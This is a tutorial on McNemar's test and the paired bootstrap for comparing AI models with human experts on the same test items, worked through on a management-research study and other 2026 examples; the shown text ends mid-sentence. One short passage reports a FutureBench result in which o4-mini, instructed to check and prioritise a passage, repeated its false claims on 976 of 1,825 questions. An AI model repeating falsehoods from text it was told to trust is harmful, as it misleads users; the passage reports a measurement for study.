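# Testing whether a model beats human experts on the same test items: McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

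## What does it mean to compare a model and experts on the same items?

A common way to measure an AI model is to count its correct answers on a set of test questions. The count is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often give the same questions to people who know the subject and compare the two scores. Suppose the model answers 63% correctly and the experts 42%. The model did better on those questions, but it might not on another set from the same source, since any particular set can happen to favor one side. McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap are two standard ways to judge how much of a difference could come from chance in which questions were chosen. Both need a record of whether the model and the experts were each right on every item, meaning a test question or case that both answered.

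Such a record presupposes an answer key, the labels used to score both sides, and that both sides faced the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Readers of published tests can seldom check whether this happened. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of the reports behind 101 benchmarks (standard test sets) for models that interpret images. Only 49 of them had a human comparison, and just one of those 49 stated a time limit for the human participants.

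### The human baseline

The human score that a model is compared with is called the human baseline, and it can take several forms. It can be one person's score, as in *Scalable and objective wound infection screening from clinical images using deep learning* (2026), which compares a model with each of four non-specialist physicians separately on the same 400 images. It can be an average across experts, as in *An ensemble machine learning model based on magnetic resonance imaging features* (2026), which averages the results of two radiologists. It can also be the score of a majority vote, which takes the answer that most panel members gave to each item, or the most popular answer if none had a majority. *Radiological staging clinical decision support model for rectal cancer lymph node metastasis* (2026) reports results for three radiologists on the same 50 scans, both individually and by majority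 vote. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline.

The choice of human baseline affects how each item is scored. One expert's answer to a multiple-choice item is either right or wrong, and so is a majority vote, but an average can be a fraction. If one of three experts gets an item right, the average score on that item is a third.

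### Editors, language models and 120 research ideas

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, made a comparison of this kind in management research to test whether a language model could learn to recognise which research ideas end up in the most prestigious journals. They used a language model to reduce 120 articles published after 30 June 2025 to short pitches of the research idea, without results, author names or the name of the journal. The task was to place each pitch in one of four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that had published the article. The researchers with expertise in management had assigned these tiers beforehand. Each tier held 30 pitches, so random guessing would score 25%.

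The experts were 48 current journal editors and editorial board members. Each rated eight pitches, for a total of 384 ratings. Each pitch got 3.2 ratings on average, and a different small group voted on each one. The experts chose from the labels Top, Top−, Good and Fair, which the researchers translated into the four tiers. An individual expert was right 36.2% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where one tier got the most votes. The researchers left out the other 31 pitches, which were ties.

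Gong and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, training existing models further on 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers. For the item-by-item comparison with the experts, they used an ensemble of two of these models. They averaged the two models' probabilities for each tier and chose the tier with the highest average.

### The 2×2 table

Score both sides right or wrong on every item, and each item falls into one of four cells. For the ensemble and the experts' majority vote on the 89 untied pitches, the counts are these:

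| | Experts right | Experts wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Model right** | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| **Model wrong** | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| **Total** | 37 | 52 | 89 |

The model's accuracy is 56/89, or 62.9%, and the experts' is 37/89, or 41.6%. The accuracy gain is the model's accuracy minus the human baseline's accuracy on the same items. Write $a$ for the number of items both sides get right, $b$ for those only the model gets right, $c$ for those only the experts get right, and $n$ for all items. Then

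$$\text{accuracy gain} = \frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{32-13}{89} \approx 0.213,$$

or 21.3 percentage points. The items that both sides get right cancel out, and the items that both get wrong never enter the sum. Statisticians call these two groups concordant; there are 44 such pitches here. The remaining 45, on which exactly one side is right, are discordant, and the whole gain comes from how they divide.

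Sorting answers this way discards some information. With four tiers, two wrong answers can differ, but an expert who rates an exceptional pitch strong counts as just as wrong as one who rates it limited.

The subtraction also works only if both accuracies are measured on the same items. The study's abstract gives a gap of 17.6 points between the best single model's 59.2% on all 120 pitches and the experts' 41.6% on 89 of them. That gap can't be computed from a 2×2 table, because 31 of the pitches have a model score but no expert score.

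The two accuracies alone are not enough to reconstruct the table. The model got 56 of 89 items right and the experts got 37, so the model-only count exceeds the experts-only count by 19, but these totals don't determine either count. The discordant items could have split 19 to 0 if the model was right wherever the experts were, or 52 to 33 if the two sides had as few correct answers in common as the totals allow. The gain is 21.3 points in either case, but a 19–0 split is much harder to attribute to chance than a 52–33 split.

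This is why the software library *evalci* (2026) works from a table of items instead of two totals. Such tables are often unavailable. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard the item-level record after computing the overall score.

### What pairing buys

When the model and the experts answer the same items, neither side can have an easier test. Using the same items can also make the estimate of the model's gain more precise. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, explains that taking the difference on each test case removes the random variation due to some cases being harder than others. This helps more when the model and the experts have trouble with the same items.

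*Grayscale ultrasound radiomics for characterizing subpleural pulmonary lesions* (2026) compares a model with the consensus of six radiologists on the same 331 lung lesions. Both were right on 223 and both wrong on 40, while the model alone was right on 27 and the radiologists alone on 41. The model's accuracy gain is (27 − 41)/331, or −4.2 percentage points, so it did slightly worse than the radiologists. If the model's errors were unrelated to the radiologists' errors, both would have been wrong on about 16 lesions rather than 40. Because of this overlap, the standard error of the gain (roughly, how far the estimate typically strays from one draw of items to another) is about 2.5 points. It would have been about 3.2 points if the model and the radiologists had judged two separate sets of 331 lesions with the same accuracies.

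On the management pitches, by contrast, the ensemble's successes seem nearly unrelated to the experts'. Both were right on 24 pitches, and we would expect 23.3 if their successes were independent. Pairing therefore adds almost no precision here, reducing the standard error only from 7.3 points to 7.2. It is still the correct calculation, and nobody can know before collecting the data whether it will add much precision.

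### From these items to new ones

The table is enough to show that the ensemble did better on these 89 pitches, getting 19 more right. We need statistics to say how it would do on pitches that nobody has tested yet.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they have to allow for the selection of questions. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) starts from the assumption that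 test questions are drawn from a larger population that nobody sees in full.

Williams borrows a distinction from experimental design between fixed factors, which are the specific things under study, and random factors, whose values come from a large pool, with the aim of generalising to new values from it. In the basic comparison of a model with experts, the items are random and both the model and the experts are fixed. The conclusion therefore applies to this model and these experts on new items of the same kind, and may not hold for other experts.

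In the management study, items of "the same kind" are pitches produced by the same procedure from recent articles in the same group of journals, with equal numbers from each tier and no ties in the experts' vote. The submissions a journal editor receives are a different population, because they include papers that no journal will ever publish and don't come in equal numbers from each tier.

### The terms a test uses

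The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the model and the human baseline have equal accuracy across the whole population of items. If so, a new item is as likely to land in the model-only cell of the 2×2 table as in the experts-only cell, and the 45 discordant pitches should split about evenly. They split 32 to 13.

A p-value measures how surprising such a departure would be. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. A small p-value can therefore mean that the two accuracies differ, but it can also mean that another assumption failed, for instance because a researcher tried several analyses and reported the one with the best result. The p-value is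 not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, since the calculation assumes that it is. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the gain. One way to construct a 95% interval is to test many possible gains (such as 0, 10 and 30 points) and keep those that the data do not contradict at the 0.05 level. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many studies will contain the true gain, though any single interval either contains it or doesn't. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a systematic review of how people interpret these results, found that many overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value. People still made fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance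 tests.

The type I error rate is how often a test finds a difference when there is none. With a cut-off of 0.05, that should happen in no more than 5% of such cases. Power is how often the test detects a real difference of a given size, and it rises with the size of the difference and the number of items.

Neither the type I error rate nor the power is the chance that a particular significant finding is wrong. If 90 of 100 models are exactly as accurate as the experts and 10 are better, a test with a 5% type I error rate and 80% power will find a difference for about 4 or 5 of the equal models and 8 of the better ones. More than a third of these findings will be false, even though the test is working as designed. Tests also miss real gains. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two independent studies, each with 80% power, test for the same real effect, both will detect it at most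 64% of the time, and only one will detect it 32% of the time.

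## How does McNemar's test work, and which version should be used?

The 45 discordant management pitches split 32 to 13 in the model's favor. McNemar's test measures how surprising that split would be if the model and the experts' majority vote were equally accurate. Its five common versions can give different p-values for the same data, sometimes on opposite sides of 0.05.

### Discordant items as coin flips

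Write $p_a$ for the probability that both sides get a new item right, $p_b$ for the probability that only the model does, and $p_c$ for the probability that only the experts do. The model's accuracy is $p_a + p_b$ and the experts' is $p_a + p_c$, so the two are equal exactly when $p_b = p_c$. If they are equal, a discordant item is as likely to favor one side as the other:

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{item discordant}) = \frac{p_b}{p_b + p_c} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

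The 45 discordant pitches then behave like 45 tosses of a fair coin. The model could still be better on pitches about leadership and the experts on pitches about pay, as long as these advantages balance out across the whole population of items. The tosses must also be independent, which they may not be when several items come from the same source.

A fair coin tossed 45 times gives 22.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{45}/2$, or about 3.35. The model's 32 is 9.5 above that average, or 2.83 standard deviations. The simplest version of the test uses a normal distribution to find the probability of a result at least this far from the average in either direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.0046.

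The 44 concordant pitches play no part in this calculation, just as they play none in the accuracy gain.

### From psychology to machine learning

The test is named after Quinn McNemar. His *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (*Psychometrika*, 1947) gave two formulas for judging such a difference. Two proportions are correlated when they come from the same people, such as the share of patients with a symptom before and after treatment.

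Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, brought the test to the attention of machine learning researchers. The paper lists nine statistical questions about evaluating classifiers, which are systems that sort examples into categories. One is which of two existing classifiers will be more accurate on new examples, given a separate test set, and Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for answering it. A comparison between a model and experts has the same form, and Dietterich notes elsewhere in the list that a classifier could come from interviewing an expert instead of from a learning algorithm.

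Most of the paper deals with the harder question of whether one learning algorithm tends to produce better classifiers than another when data are scarce. McNemar's test has two weaknesses here. It compares classifiers from a single round of training, but different training examples or a different random starting point might have produced different ones. It also requires setting aside some data for testing, which leaves fewer examples for training. Even so, Dietterich found that for algorithms that can be run only once, McNemar's test was the only one of five tests with an acceptable type I error rate.

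Neither weakness matters when the question is about a finished model, because it won't be retrained between the test and its use. Both matter if researchers draw conclusions about the training method. Gong and colleagues want to show that fine-tuning on publication records works in general, but we can't infer from a p-value for one ensemble how well a newly trained one would do. The four models they fine-tuned for management all scored between 55.0% and 59.2% on the 120 pitches, which is more informative on this point.

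Dietterich also examined a common alternative that treats the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of items. This unpaired test can be badly wrong when the model and the experts tend to get the same items wrong. For the lung ultrasound study in the previous section, it gives a p-value of about 0.19 for the difference in accuracy, while the simplest version of McNemar's test gives about 0.09. Neither result is significant, but the unpaired test makes the evidence look much weaker than it is.

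### Five ways to calculate the p-value

As before, $b$ is the number of items that only the model gets right and $c$ the number that only the experts get right.

**The asymptotic test** uses the normal approximation above. It is usually written in squared form, as in Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025):

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{19^2}{45} \approx 8.02, \qquad p \approx 0.0046.$$

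The result is the square of the 2.83 standard deviations. Software compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. "Asymptotic" means the approximation improves as the number of discordant items grows.

**The continuity-corrected test** makes the difference smaller by one before squaring it:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{18^2}{45} = 7.20, \qquad p \approx 0.0073.$$

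Allen Edwards proposed this continuity correction in 1948 because counts are discrete while the normal curve is continuous. With 45 discordant items, $b-c$ is always odd, so its possible values are two apart, and subtracting one from $|b-c|$ shifts it by half a step. Dietterich used this version, and Raschka, in a tutorial series on evaluating machine learning models, calls it the more commonly used variant today.

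**The exact conditional test** replaces the approximation with the actual coin-toss probabilities:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \approx 0.0066.$$

For the management pitches, the sum is the probability of 13 or fewer heads in 45 tosses. Doubling it includes equally lopsided splits in the other direction. If $b = c$, the p-value is 1. The test is conditional because it fixes the total number of discordant items at 45 and calculates probabilities only for how they could split.

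**The mid-p test** starts from the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the split that occurred:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{b+c}{b}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \approx 0.0066 - 0.0021 = 0.0045.$$

This amounts to counting the observed result at half its weight in each tail. The reason for doing so is easiest to see with a one-sided test. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values should average one half, but exact p-values average more than that because they count the observed result in full. Giving it half weight brings the average to exactly one half. (When $b = c$, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of that even split.)

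**The exact unconditional test**, which Samy Suissa and Jonathan Shuster published in 1991, also allows for the fact that another sample of 89 pitches might have contained 40 or 50 discordant items instead of 45. For every possible number of discordant items $m$, it finds the splits that would give a $z$ at least as large as the observed $z = |b-c|/\sqrt{b+c}$, and adds up their probabilities. That total depends on $\pi$, the unknown probability that an item is discordant. The test therefore tries every value of $\pi$ and keeps the largest result:

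$$p = 2 \max_{0<\pi<1} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\pi^m(1-\pi)^{n-m}\, P\!\left(X_m \ge \frac{m + z\sqrt{m}}{2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of all items and $X_m$ is the number of heads in $m$ fair tosses. This is the only version in which the concordant items matter at all, since they affect which values of $m$ are likely. It requires a numerical search, whereas a spreadsheet can handle the other four.

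For the management pitches, the choice of version makes little practical difference. The first four p-values range from 0.0045 to 0.0073, all below the stricter cut-off of 0.0125 that applies because Gong and colleagues tested their ensemble against four comparators. They are inconsistent about which version they used, naming the exact test in their methods section but reporting a corrected chi-squared of 7.20 and a p-value of 0.00729 in their results table. Readers can work out which version produced the result only because the paper also includes the 2×2 counts.

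### Why an exact test can be too cautious

The versions are more likely to lead to different conclusions when a result is close to the cut-off. Suppose 46 discordant pitches were split 30 to 16. The asymptotic p-value (0.039) and the mid-p value (0.040) would be significant, but the exact p-value (0.054) and the corrected one (0.055) would not.

The exact test can't have a type I error rate of exactly 5% because only whole-number splits are possible. With 46 discordant items, a 31–15 split has an exact p-value of 0.026, and the next most lopsided split, 30–16, has one of 0.054. A researcher who wants a type I error rate of at most 5% can therefore reject the null hypothesis only if the split is 31–15 or more lopsided, which makes the true error rate 2.6%. Statisticians call such a test conservative. It has less power, so it misses some real differences that a less conservative test would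 detect.

The mid-p test does reject at 30–16, so its error rate is 5.4% when there are exactly 46 discordant items. With 45 discordant items, the mid-p and exact tests both start rejecting at 30–15 and have an error rate of 3.6%. Since the number of discordant items varies from sample to sample, the mid-p test's overall error rate is an average of values above and below 5%. The exact test's overall rate is usually well below 5% because none of the values being averaged exceeds 5%.

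### How the versions perform

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) measured how much this matters in practice by calculating the type I error rate of all five versions in 9,595 scenarios, using a 5% cut-off. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates from 0% to 100%, and five degrees of association between the two sides' results. They added up the probabilities of all possible tables instead of simulating data, so the rates contain no simulation noise.

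They also calculated how many pairs each version needs to reach 80% power. The last column below gives that number for a true difference of 25 percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of success rate and association.

| Version | Mean type I error rate | Highest type I error rate | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asymptotic | 4.30% | 5.37% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.90% | 3.57% | 50 |
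| Exact conditional | 2.01% | 3.67% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | 43 |

The means are somewhat low because the scenarios include many success rates near 0% or 100%, which produce few discordant pairs. Fagerland and colleagues expect error rates closer to 5% in typical studies. Larger samples also bring the rates closer to 5%, but not fully. In scenarios with 65 to 100 pairs, the range that includes the management study, the exact conditional test still averaged only 2.63%, while the mid-p test averaged 4.16%.

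Fagerland and colleagues recommend never using the exact conditional test or the continuity-corrected test. Both need about six or seven more pairs than the mid-p test to detect a 25-point difference, and the mid-p test still controlled the false positive rate in every scenario they examined. They are especially critical of the corrected test because it is an inexact approximation of the exact conditional test, which is itself too conservative.

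Their results also undermine the traditional advice to use the asymptotic test for large samples and the exact test for small ones. Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Calculate McNemar's Test to Compare Two Machine Learning Classifiers*, for example, recommends the exact test if either discordant count is below 25, as the experts' count of 13 is. Yet the asymptotic test's type I error rate exceeded 5% in only 3.7% of the scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs, compared with 52% of those with 65 to 100 pairs, and never by much in either group.

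A large sample doesn't guarantee that the versions will agree, either. Fagerland and colleagues reanalyzed a study of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, whose doctors recorded whether they had a complete response before and after an additional round of treatment. Only 22 patients changed status, with 16 gaining a complete response and 6 losing one. The change was significant at the 5% level with the asymptotic test (p = 0.033), the exact unconditional test (p = 0.034) and the mid-p test (p = 0.035), but not with the exact conditional test (p = 0.053) or the corrected asymptotic test (p = 0.055).

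### The case for a guaranteed error rate

The exact conditional test still has an advantage, because it is guaranteed to keep the type I error rate at or below the chosen cut-off, whatever the true accuracies and however many items there are. The mid-p test has no such guarantee. It performed well in 9,595 scenarios, but these all had at most 100 pairs and a 5% cut-off. Researchers who make several comparisons often need a stricter cut-off, such as the 1.25% in the management study, but Fagerland and colleagues didn't test any stricter cut-offs.

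One can also argue that the relevant error rate is the one for the number of discordant items actually observed. With 46 such items, the mid-p test's error rate is 5.4%, and a researcher may not care that it would have been lower with 45. On this view, only the conditional test guarantees an error rate of at most 5%.

The weight these arguments deserve depends on how much harm a false positive would do. If a regulator will approve a diagnostic model based on one test, a firm limit on the error rate may justify using a few more items. But the exact unconditional test also guarantees a limit on the overall error rate, and it needed only 43 pairs where the exact conditional test needed 49. Anyone who wants a guarantee without losing much power can therefore use the unconditional test if they have the software. According to Fagerland and colleagues, the only program that offered it in 2013 was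 StatXact, a commercial package. The conditional test is better only for those who insist that the guarantee hold for the observed number of discordant items.

The mid-p test seems the best default for most comparisons of a model with experts. Expert answers are expensive, so wasting statistical power is a serious drawback. The mid-p test's error rate might occasionally be a fraction of a point above 5%, but this is a small concern next to the other uncertainties in such studies. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small to moderate samples.

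Researchers should choose the version before they see the results. With a 30–16 split, someone who chose afterwards could report either a significant or a non-significant finding. Researchers should also publish $b$ and $c$ so that readers can calculate the other conditional versions.

Papers published in 2026 still use the two versions that Fagerland and colleagues advise against. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact test to compare methods of correcting formal problem descriptions written by language models. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) uses the corrected test to compare language models on pairs of Ukrainian sentences. Software may be part of the reason, since the exact test is the default in Statsmodels, a widely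 used Python library. Both versions are conservative, which makes false positives rarer, so using them doesn't make the papers' significant results suspect. Results that narrowly missed significance are worth another look.

### Does the test compare accuracies?

According to Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial, McNemar's test only shows whether two models disagree in the same way, because it leaves out the items that both got right or both got wrong. The tutorial says the test is "not commenting on whether one model is more or less accurate" than another.

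This is a mistake. Because the accuracy gain depends only on the discordant items, "the disagreements are balanced" and "the accuracies are equal" are the same hypothesis. The formula can even be rewritten so that the accuracies appear in it:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{(b-c)/n}{\sqrt{b+c}\,/n} = \frac{\text{accuracy gain}}{\text{standard error if the true gain is zero}}.$$

For the management pitches, the difference of 21.3 points divided by its standard error of 7.5 points is again 2.83. Dietterich shows that a test of the difference between two error rates becomes McNemar's test once its standard error accounts for the pairing. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* (2022), a paper on methods for ranking candidate drug molecules, writes the statistic as a difference in recall (the share of active molecules that each method finds) divided by its standard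 error.

A significant result is therefore evidence that the two accuracies differ, and the split shows which side did better, but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. In an example from Raschka, two models score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 items. If they differ on 12 items, split 11 to 1, the asymptotic p-value is 0.0039. That is close to the 0.0046 for the management pitches, but the gain is 0.1 percentage points instead of 21.3. The p-value depends only on how the discordant items split, so it would be the same if those 12 items had come from a test of 20 items or a million.

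The tutorial suggests reporting an odds ratio alongside the p-value to show the size of the effect. For paired data this is usually $b/c$, which, like the test, ignores the items that both got right or both got wrong. It is 11 in Raschka's example and about 2.5 for the management pitches, so the trivial gain has an odds ratio more than four times that of the large one.

It is better to report the accuracy gain itself with a confidence interval. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (2025) gives a formula for the variance of a paired difference. With the observed counts filled in, the standard error is

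$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{89}\sqrt{45 - \frac{361}{89}} \approx 0.072.$$

A simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gain, from 7.3 to 35.4 points. Its standard error is slightly smaller than the test's, because the test assumes that the true gain is zero, so the interval and the test can occasionally disagree about a borderline result. Toshiro Tango's interval avoids this by recalculating the standard error for each possible gain. It excludes zero exactly when the asymptotic test is significant at the 0.05 level. For the management pitches, it runs from 6.8 to 35.0 points.

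The data are thus compatible with the model being either modestly or far better than the experts' vote. In Raschka's example, the simple interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17 points, so even a 0.17-point advantage would make little difference for most purposes.

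## How does the paired bootstrap work, and when is it preferable to McNemar's test?

McNemar's test needs a single right/wrong score for the model and for the expert on each item. Many comparisons of models with experts instead use the average score of several experts, or a measure defined only for the whole test set. The paired bootstrap can handle both. It simulates new test sets by resampling the collected items and measures how much the model's gain over the experts varies between them.

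### Redrawing the items

The ideal way to learn how much the accuracy gain varies would be to test the model and the experts on thousands of fresh sets of 89 pitches. Nobody can afford that, so the bootstrap uses the 89 pitches as a stand-in for the population they came from:

1. Pick one of the $n$ items at random, copy both sides' scores on it into a new set, and put the item back. Continue until the new set also has $n$ items.
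2. Calculate the gain on the new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, usually about 10,000.
4. Sort the resulting gains. The range that contains the middle 95% is a confidence interval, and their standard deviation is an estimate of the standard error.

Because each pitch goes back before the next draw, a new set (a resample) contains some pitches several times and omits about 33 of the 89 on average. One resample might have 35 pitches that only the model got right and 11 that only the experts got right, for a gain of 24/89, or 27.0 percentage points. The next might have 28 and 17, for a gain of 12.4 percentage points.

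The pairing happens in the first step, where each item drawn keeps both the model's score and the experts' score. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes this in programming terms as drawing one list of item numbers in each round and applying it to every method under comparison. Drawing the model's items and the experts' items separately would treat the two scores as if they came from different tests and lose any precision gained from pairing.

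The procedure assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. It also can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If these 89 pitches suit the model unusually well, most of the resamples will too, and the whole interval will be too high.

### From Efron to machine translation

Resampling is older than the bootstrap. According to *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024), R. A. Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman introduced the idea in the 1930s, but they drew without replacement. Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, introduced the bootstrap in 1979 in *Bootstrap Methods: Another Look at the Jackknife*. (The jackknife is an earlier technique that leaves out one observation at a time.)

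Machine translation researchers particularly needed the paired bootstrap because there is no simple formula for the standard error of their standard measure, BLEU. BLEU scores a system over a whole test set by how many short word sequences its output shares with human translations. In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004), Philipp Koehn resampled the test sentences, keeping both systems' translations with each one, recalculated both BLEU scores each time, and counted how often one system beat the other.

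In their 2012 paper *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (natural language processing), Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, David Burkett and Dan Klein then checked how trustworthy such results are. They treated the Brown corpus, about 24,000 English sentences, as the entire population, so they knew which of any two parsers (programs that analyze sentence structure) was truly better. They then drew many test sets of 1,600 sentences and calculated a bootstrap p-value for each pair of parsers. Of the 942 p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, 869 (92%) came from test sets on which the truly better parser had won.

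This is encouraging, but the percentage depends on how far apart the parsers were, and 1,600 items is far more than most panels of experts can answer. The 2012 version of the method is still in use: *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) cites it for its comparisons, with 10,000 resamples.

### A formula for right/wrong scores

When the model and the experts are each scored right or wrong on every item, the standard error can be calculated without simulation. The model's score minus the experts' score is 1 on the $b$ items that only the model got right, −1 on the $c$ items that only the experts got right, and 0 on the rest. The accuracy gain is the average of these differences.

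A single random draw from the items therefore gives 1 with probability $b/n$ and −1 with probability $c/n$. Its mean is $(b-c)/n$. Squaring turns both 1 and −1 into 1, so the mean of the squared difference is $(b+c)/n$, and the variance of one draw is

$$\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2.$$

A resample averages $n$ independent draws, which divides the variance by $n$. Taking the square root gives the bootstrap standard error:

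$$\text{SE}_{\text{boot}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The simple interval in the previous section uses this same formula, so the bootstrap standard error for the management pitches is again 7.2 points. It depends only on the two discordant counts and the total number of items, so it doesn't matter how many of the other 44 pitches both sides got right and how many both got wrong.

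Readers can use the formula to calculate an interval for any paper that publishes its discordant counts. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured whether instructions to check a passage and give it priority made language models more likely to repeat false claims from it. Of 1,825 questions, o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 and away from it on 6, which raised its rate of false answers by 53.2 percentage points. The formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points and an interval of about 51 to 55 points.

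### Reading off an interval

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled gains. For the management pitches, that is 6.7 to 34.8 points. The gain can only change in steps of 1/89, or 1.1 points, so another run of 10,000 resamples may move either end by that much. The simple interval and Tango's interval from the previous section are within a point of it at both ends, so all three are roughly 7 to 35 points.

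A less common alternative, often called the basic interval, uses the resamples to estimate how far the observed gain might be from the true gain. The lower percentile is 14.6 points below the observed gain of 21.3. If resamples can fall that far below the sample, the sample could be equally far below the population, so the upper limit is 21.3 + 14.6, or 36.0 points after rounding. The same reasoning puts the lower limit at 7.9. *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (O'Connor, 2018), a set of lecture slides, includes a theorem that this kind of interval has approximately the right coverage, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

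The percentile and basic intervals differ noticeably only when the resampled gains are skewed. In 1987 Efron proposed the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval for such cases. It replaces the usual 2.5 and 97.5 percentiles with ones that adjust for skew and for resampled gains that fall mostly on one side of the original estimate. The resampled gains for the management pitches are nearly symmetric, so the correction makes almost no difference. It matters more for measures that have a ceiling or involve ratios.

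The number of resamples affects only the simulation noise. With 1,000 resamples, about 25 should fall below the true lower percentile, but the count could easily be 20 or 30. With 10,000, the count should be about 250, give or take 16. O'Connor recommends 10,000 to 100,000. Running more takes very little compute, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 89 items.

### Why a p-value requires a shift

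The resampled gains can also produce a p-value, but this takes an extra step. A p-value is calculated assuming that the true gain is zero, but the resamples come from data with a gain of 21.3 points, so their gains center on 21.3. About half of them will exceed the observed gain whether or not the model is really better.

The solution is to subtract the observed gain from every resampled gain, so that they center on zero as the null hypothesis requires. The two-sided p-value is then the share of shifted gains at least as far from zero as the observed gain:

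$$p = \frac{1}{R}\,\#\left\{\, r : |g^*_r - g| \ge |g| \,\right\},$$

where $g$ is the observed gain, $g^*_r$ is the gain in resample $r$, and $R$ is the number of resamples. Without the subtraction, a resample counts if its gain is at least twice the observed gain, or is zero or below. For the management pitches, about 16 in 10,000 resamples have a gain of 42.7 points or more and about 21 have a gain of zero or less, so the p-value is about 0.0037.

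Many papers skip the shift and count how often the resampled gain falls on the opposite side of zero from the observed gain. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), a paper on shortening the prompts given to language models, computes the share of resampled gains at or below zero and the share at or above zero, then doubles the smaller share. For the management pitches, this gives a p-value of 0.0042. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* uses essentially the same rule when it calls a result significant if the percentile interval excludes zero.

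Berg-Kirkpatrick and his coauthors explain why this shortcut usually works. If the resampled gains are symmetric around the observed gain, as many fall below zero as rise above twice the observed gain. For measures that average over items, symmetry is a good approximation in large test sets but may not be in small ones. When it isn't, the shortcut still describes the confidence interval, but only the shifted version directly simulates a true gain of zero.

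Even the shifted version only approximates a true gain of zero, because it moves the center of the resampled gains but leaves their spread unchanged. If the true gain were zero, 45 discordant pitches would imply a standard error of 7.5 points, the figure used in McNemar's test, but the resamples have a standard error of 7.2. The smaller standard error makes the bootstrap p-value of 0.0037 slightly smaller than the four McNemar p-values in the previous section, the lowest of which is 0.0045. The difference is harmless here, but the bootstrap becomes unreliable when only a handful of items are discordant.

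### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

Papers often give a separate interval for each side's accuracy, but these intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a significant difference. Gong and colleagues also compared their ensemble with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 general-purpose models they tested. On all 120 pitches, the ensemble scored 60.8%, with a bootstrap interval from 51.7% to 69.2%. Gemini, answering each pitch once, scored 43.3%, with a simple interval from 34.5% to 52.2%. The intervals overlap slightly, yet McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.009.

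Two such intervals avoid overlapping only if the gain is more than 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. This is too strict even when the scores come from unrelated sets of items, because their errors partly cancel. If the standard errors are equal, the gain must be 41% larger than an ordinary unpaired test requires. With paired data, the required gain can be even further above what is needed. When the model and experts struggle with the same items, their scores rise and fall together from sample to sample, so the gain varies less.

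Suppose a model scores 80% and the experts 75% on 400 items. The separate intervals are 76% to 84% and 71% to 79%, however the discordant items split. Yet the same two scores could produce either of these results:

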